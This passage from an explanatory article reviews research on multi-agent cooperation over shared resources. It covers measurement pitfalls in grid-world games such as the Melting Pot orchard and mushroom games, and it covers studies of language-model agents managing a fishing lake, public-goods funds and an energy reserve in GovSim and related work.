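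Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in the orchard, but acknowledge that this number stays high if agents pick nothing. The five-spot patch described earlier shows this problem and how two other measures can also mislead. One is Perolat's sustainability measure, the average time at which agents pick apples. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses the other, which divides the harvest in each round by the largest harvest the stock can sustain. The table applies that ratio to the whole 1,000-step episode.

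| What the agent does | Apples picked | Apples left | Average picking time | Harvest ÷ sustainable harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips the patch at the start | 5 | 0 | near 0 | 0.1 |
| Picks nothing | 0 | 5 | none | 0 |
| Picks one apple at step 990 | 1 | 4 | 990 | 0.02 |
| Always leaves three | about 50 | 3 | about 500 | about 1 |

The agent that picks nothing leaves the most apples, and the one that picks a single apple near the end gets the highest sustainability score. The agent that strips the patch harvests only a tenth of what the patch could sustain over the whole episode, which could look like caution. Calculating this ratio for each round would reveal the overharvesting at the start. The 2025 paper also records how long the stock lasts, which would distinguish this agent from those that pick one apple or none.

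### Few training runs

Many of these averages come from only three or five training runs, and the more recent *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also uses five.

An average over only a few runs is uncertain. A standard 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Willis and colleagues' orchard agents that kept a third of their rewards had an average return of 295 and a standard deviation of 171, so the interval runs from about 83 to 507, which includes both a collapsed orchard and an almost fully recovered one. If the orchard collapsed in some runs and recovered in others, the average may not describe any of them well, so researchers should show each run separately.

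Trivedi and colleagues checked the contest ranking by discarding the best and worst quarters of the episodes. The ranking stayed the same, although the teams were much closer together. This makes it less likely that a few unusual episodes determined the ranking, but it can't show whether retraining with the same methods would produce equally good agents.

Long training time is one reason studies use so few runs. Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps of training in Coins, one of the simpler games, takes about 150 hours with one of the publicly available Melting Pot training programs and under three hours in SocialJax. Faster software should make more runs practical. However, the settings Guo and colleagues list for Clean Up specify a single seed, so it is unclear how many runs they used to calculate the averages and standard deviations they report.

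### Bots that never retaliate

Because the mushroom bots never change their preferences, exploiting them has no consequences. Some bots in Coins do retaliate. If the focal agent takes three of one bot's coins within 150 steps, that bot takes coins of both colours for the next 150 steps. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal agent maximises its score against such a bot by taking only coins of its own colour. A high score here is much better evidence of cooperation, though a purely selfish agent would have the same reason to cooperate.

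Even the bots that retaliate follow fixed rules and never learn. In the mushroom game, people or learning agents might stop eating greens if they noticed that a visitor was exploiting them. A score against fixed bots can't show how long exploitation would keep working against players who adapt.

### What other researchers can check

Guo and colleagues report that DeepMind never released the code for the three baseline algorithms in the Melting Pot 2.0 report, so other researchers can't repeat the original training exactly. They can still test new agents with the games, bots and evaluation scripts. They can also reanalyse the published evaluation results, which are available to view according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Guo and colleagues have released their own training code, but it can't be used to check the original results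 because their version of the game has different rules and gives agents a simplified grid instead of an image.

### Measures that separate the explanations

*Coordination Matters* (2026) argues for measures that suit each environment instead of one universal score. In the mushroom game, four measures together could distinguish restraint from foresight, incompetence and exploitation:

- **Choice:** which mushroom the agent eats when a red and a green are equally close.
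- **Cost to itself:** its return compared with that of a skilled selfish agent (one that has had staged training) playing with the same companions.
- **Effect on others:** the other players' return compared with what they get when an idle agent takes its place.
- **Competence:** how often it eats a mushroom that is within easy reach. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of tasks that agents finish once they have everything they need.

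| Explanation | Choice | Own return compared with a skilled selfish agent | Others' return compared with an idle agent | Eats food within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Mostly green | Clearly lower | Higher | Usually |
| Foresight | Mostly green | About the same | Higher | Usually |
| Incompetence | No clear pattern | Much lower | Little different | Seldom |
| Exploitation | Mostly red | About the same | No higher | Usually |

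The same diet can fit different explanations depending on what the other agents eat. On the invented map, a visitor that eats only greens among four green-eating bots gets 133 when it could have had 307, and raises each bot's return from 107 to 133, which fits restraint. Among four red-eating bots, the same visitor gets 27, compared with about 35 for one that starts on reds and switches in time. Eating only greens here gives up little and raises each bot's return from 20 to 97, which is closer to foresight.

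An agent might also eat greens out of habit, without responding to its companions. Researchers would need to test it in several groups, including some with bots that retaliate, and repeat the training enough times to see whether the pattern holds.

In the orchard, researchers should record whether an agent leaves the last apple in a patch when a rival is close enough to take it. They should also count how often agents hit one another with the beam, since the apples may survive only because the beam has removed some agents from the game.

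## Do agents built on language models hold back from a shared resource?

Some do, depending on the model, whether the agents can talk, and the story around the game. In 2024, most groups of language-model agents emptied a shared lake within a month or two. A year later, groups built on a few models kept the same lake stocked for the whole game. But in 2026, agents that could not talk drained a shared energy reserve when electricity was scarce, although using slightly less each round would have preserved it.

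### What these agents bring to the game

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Researchers turn one into a player by describing the game in a prompt, asking for a decision, carrying it out and reporting the result in the next prompt.

An agent in the apple orchard has to learn by playing that apples may not grow back, whereas a language-model agent usually reads the regrowth rule in its prompt. The language model's training text probably included accounts of overfishing, Hardin's example of the overgrazed pasture and Ostrom's studies of fishing communities. A language-model agent can also suggest a quota to the other agents in plain language and complain when one of them exceeds it.

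An agent built on a language model usually adapts only through what it remembers of earlier rounds, instead of learning by trial and error, because its network stays fixed during the game. This makes selfishness harder to define. A grid-world agent that learns only from its own reward is selfish by design, whereas a language model's priorities come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

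### A lake that doubles every month

Most of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents, all copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then all fish at once. The catches become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. A full game lasts 12 months, but fishing ends permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons.

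If *h<sub>t</sub>* is the stock at the start of month *t* and *c<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s catch, the stock one month later is

$$h_{t+1}=\min\Big(100,\;2\big(h_t-\sum_i c_i\big)\Big)$$

Suppose each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake. That leaves 50, which double to 100, so the group can do the same every month. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 remain and the next month starts with 80. After another 12 tons each, 20 remain and the third month starts with 40. That is less than the 60 tons the agents want in total, so the lake runs out.

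An agent still has a selfish reason to take more than 10 tons. One extra ton leaves the lake 2 tons lower the following month. If all five agents then cut their catches equally to refill it, the agent that took the extra ton loses only 0.4 tons. This is the same kind of dilemma as the pasture with five herdsmen. But everyone can see who took too much, so the others may object or retaliate.

GovSim has two other games with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 percent of a river.

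Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times per game. Of the 13 models in their main results, eight never lasted the full 12 months and usually lasted only one or two. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successful runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. All of these models are now old, so the figures are only a starting point for judging what language models can do today.

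### Bad arithmetic or greed?

Piatti and colleagues also asked the models for harvest decisions outside the group. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. This correlation suggests that many groups failed because their agents misjudged what the lake could support, though a strong link is unsurprising because the test closely resembles the game.

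Preventing the agents from talking to one another increased overuse by about 22 percent among the four models that succeeded in more than a tenth of their runs. In most conversations, the agents settled on catches at or below the sustainable limit. Communication also helped the people in Janssen's experiments, who harvested more when they could send one another messages.

Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. But the sentence included the sustainable amount, so the agents no longer had to calculate it, and the improvement could have come from the moral idea, the number or both.

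### A greedy newcomer

In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to agree on how to share the resource. A fifth agent, which had not seen those months, then joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. This resembles Melting Pot's resident mode, because the original agents outnumber the outsider.

| Measure | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
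|---|---|---|
| Runs lasting 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency (maximum 100) | 55.0 | 31.3 |
| Equality (maximum 100) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Harvests above the sustainable limit | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could easily be chance. Average gain fell more strikingly, by nearly half.

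These averages include the newcomer's own harvest, whereas Melting Pot's main score leaves out the outsiders. If the newcomer took more than its share, as the fall in equality suggests, the original agents lost more than the table shows. Unlike Melting Pot's focal agents, they also had the advantage of being able to argue with the newcomer. In one run, the newcomer harvested heavily at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

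### Replications and mixed groups

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game with some of the original models and several others, using three to five runs per setup. Agents running on GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months in every run, and each caught almost exactly 120 tons, the total from taking 10 a month. GPT-4o agents also survived every time but caught only 71 tons each, much less than the lake could sustain.

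The GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons and emptied the lake immediately. When Curvo and colleagues added the sentence about everyone taking too much, the same model scored a perfect 120. The sentence probably wouldn't have changed the behavior of a model that simply took as much as possible, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini's main problem was working out the limit.

They then put the two kinds of agent in the same lake.

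| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | all | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 2 | a third | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 3 | none | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4 | none | 1.3 | 23.6 |

The results depend so much on the mix because the agents fish once before they first talk. Suppose each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10. With one GPT-4o-mini agent, the second month starts with 80 tons, and the lake can refill if each agent takes at most 6. With two, the month starts with 60 tons, and each agent can take at most 2. With three, it starts with 40 tons, and the lake can't refill in a month even if nobody fishes.

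GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches after talking with DeepSeek-V3 agents, but in some groups they did so too late. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, although groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect record. As in Melting Pot, agents' success with familiar partners poorly predicted their success with unfamiliar ones.

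More recent models still vary widely when researchers change the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents also make their own rules. In one of the paper's games, groups lasted an average of 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Groups of identical agents can also fail because they all reason the same way. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without conversation or the universalization sentence. When each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best response, the groups gained a total of 207. If every agent predicts that the others will leave plenty of fish, for example, all of them may take too much. The total rose to 400 when the agents instead worked out a division of labour from their assigned roles and the situation they all saw. This method changed how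 the agents coordinated but added no reward for generosity.

### Does more reasoning make agents more selfish?

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these models contribute less to public goods than ordinary models do, but a replication of GovSim found that they manage a shared resource better.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a game in which each of four players could keep some money or put it into a fund that doubled it and split it equally among them. A contributor gets back half of what it gives, so contributing is much like eating a green mushroom. The next table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials of a single round.

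| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | with extended thinking | 93% |

The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning. A cleaner comparison used only GPT-4o, whose contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps before deciding.

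Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games with every mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions fell as the game went on. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50 percent.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a fund that multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for ordinary models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models. No agent built on an ordinary model gave 5 tokens or fewer in any round, but o1-mini agents did so 69 percent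 of the time.

More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort, but its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 per round, less than the 40 that agents would get if nobody contributed, rewarded or punished. Agents at high effort used punishment much more often relative to reward, which probably explains the lower payoff, because each punishment takes three tokens from its target and one from the punisher.

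In GovSim, by contrast, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general models of similar size. An agent in GovSim has to calculate how much the lake can support, and a wrong answer hurts everyone, including itself. In a single round of a public goods game, however, an agent that calculates correctly finds that it earns more by keeping its money. Reasoning may therefore make agents better at planning ahead but less willing to sacrifice. A proper test would put the same models through both games.

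Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 56.8 percent in version 3. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor, though these rates are weak evidence of how many fish a model would take from a shared stock.

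### Draining an energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested agents that could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Four copies of one model played households that generate some electricity by day and need more at night. Each could store energy, cut some of its demand, contribute to a shared reserve, or draw on it. The researchers prompted each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone.

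The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. Each agent needs 2.75 kWh more per round than it generates, so the group needs 11 kWh. The researchers kept this demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve regrew. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each in every condition, with 24 rounds per run.

They measured the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two columns give the gap for simulated selfish agents that value each round at 90 or 95 percent of the one before.

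| Demand ÷ fastest regrowth | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Selfish, 90% | Selfish, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could keep up with demand and overused it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 runs ended a round with the reserve almost or completely empty.

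A small saving would have been enough. The reserve can regrow by up to 9.17 kWh per round in this condition, so the group needed to save 1.83 kWh. Ignoring wear and storage losses, that is about 0.46 kWh per agent, or less than 5 percent of each agent's nightly demand of 10 kWh. Because the agents didn't save enough early on, they had to buy electricity from the grid later, and they made at least 93 percent of these purchases in the second half of the game.

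The more patient selfish agents in the simulation preserved the reserve, so selfishness alone can't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the language models' behaviour to that of impatient agents, but don't claim that the models discount the future. Poor planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Asking for more reasoning in the scarcest condition cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

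The simulated selfish agents also had an easier task in one respect, because they followed fixed policies in a game that never ended, whereas the language models had to make a new decision each round. Two of the three models were lightweight versions, so the experiment doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would behave.

### Hundreds of agents

Four or five agents can monitor one another, but a popular AI assistant may share a resource with thousands of copies of itself. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each to write selfish strategies and strategies that put the group first, then turn them into computer code. The code played the game, so the researchers didn't need to query a model in every round.

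In the common-pool game, a greedy agent takes an equal share of the stock and a restrained one takes half that much. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone is greedy, the stock is gone after one round. Agents can't communicate, and they see only how many others were restrained in the previous round.

With four players, Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture of selfish and group-minded agents. With 64 players, even a group of only its group-minded strategies got just halfway from the worst possible result to the best. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well together at every group size, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

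Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. When the users' agents met in groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up with group-minded agents, and the welfare score was 91 percent. In groups of 64, only 19 percent ended up with them, and the score fell to 15 percent.

Small groups help because some contain only group-minded agents, which earn a lot, so other agents copy them. If half of all agents are group-minded, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing no selfish agents. For a group of 64, the chance is almost zero. Trained agents in the apple orchard also failed as their groups grew.

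### How far do the results compare with grid-world agents?

Language-model agents in GovSim can be compared only loosely with trained agents in a grid world, because they face different difficulties. A GovSim agent knows the regrowth rule and makes 12 harvest decisions, while a grid-world agent has to infer the rule from its rewards, find the apples and reach them before its rivals, over a thousand steps or more. In the orchard, cooperation among trained agents broke down as they slowly learned that restraint leaves more for others. Language-model agents that empty a lake in the first month haven't been through that learning.

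Even in the same grid world, language models have played under different conditions from trained agents. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) placed them in Melting Pot's orchard alongside trained bots. The language models chose high-level actions instead of individual steps, and they made two moves for every one by a bot. Moving twice as fast gives an agent a better chance of reaching an apple first, so the language models' scores aren't comparable with the standard ones.

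The incentives of trained agents and language models are easier to compare than their scores. The earlier Schelling diagrams showed that both have an incentive to defect in the orchard.

Results are also easier to interpret when selfish players and players who miscalculate take different amounts. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a game in which four players each take up to 30 tokens from a pool, and every token is worth less the more the group takes. The group earns the most if each player takes about 11.5. If all four are selfish and calculate correctly, each takes about 18.4. If all four take 25, the tokens have negative value. Researchers could therefore distinguish restraint from competent selfishness, and both from miscalculation, which is difficult when a GovSim group catches every fish in the lake.

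### Do the models just recognise the story?

Fishing grounds and pastures are the textbook examples of a commons, so a model could hold back because it learned the moral of these stories in training. Partly out of a similar concern, Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the game would be repeated, since the models might have learned from their training text that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

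Most models in the original GovSim tests failed despite the familiar story, so recognizing it isn't enough for success. But the story does affect what models do. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishing game and changed the story to a shared house where rubbish builds up and the residents have to remove it. Of 11 models, three survived every run of the fishing game and eight survived every run of the rubbish game.

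The agents sometimes discussed taking turns in the house, but never at the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the custom of sharing household chores from their training text, and that they may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Under either explanation, a model's failure at the lake is weak evidence that it would misuse other shared resources.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the payoffs of well-known games so that the familiar behaviour was no longer a good strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing if the responder rejects it. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should turn down any offer below 40.

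Only one of the 12 models drew the line in the right place, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Two others moved part of the way towards it, and two moved in the wrong direction. In another test, reversing the order of the two listed actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and none of the games involved harvesting, so the results can't show that GovSim's successful groups were repeating a memorized lesson, but they do give researchers reason to check.

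A small change to GovSim would allow such a check. If the lake refilled to 100 tons every month regardless of the catch, leaving fish in the water would help nobody, and each agent should take 20 tons. A model that still took 10 would be following the story of the overfished lake, while one that took 20 here and 10 in the original game would be responding to the rules.
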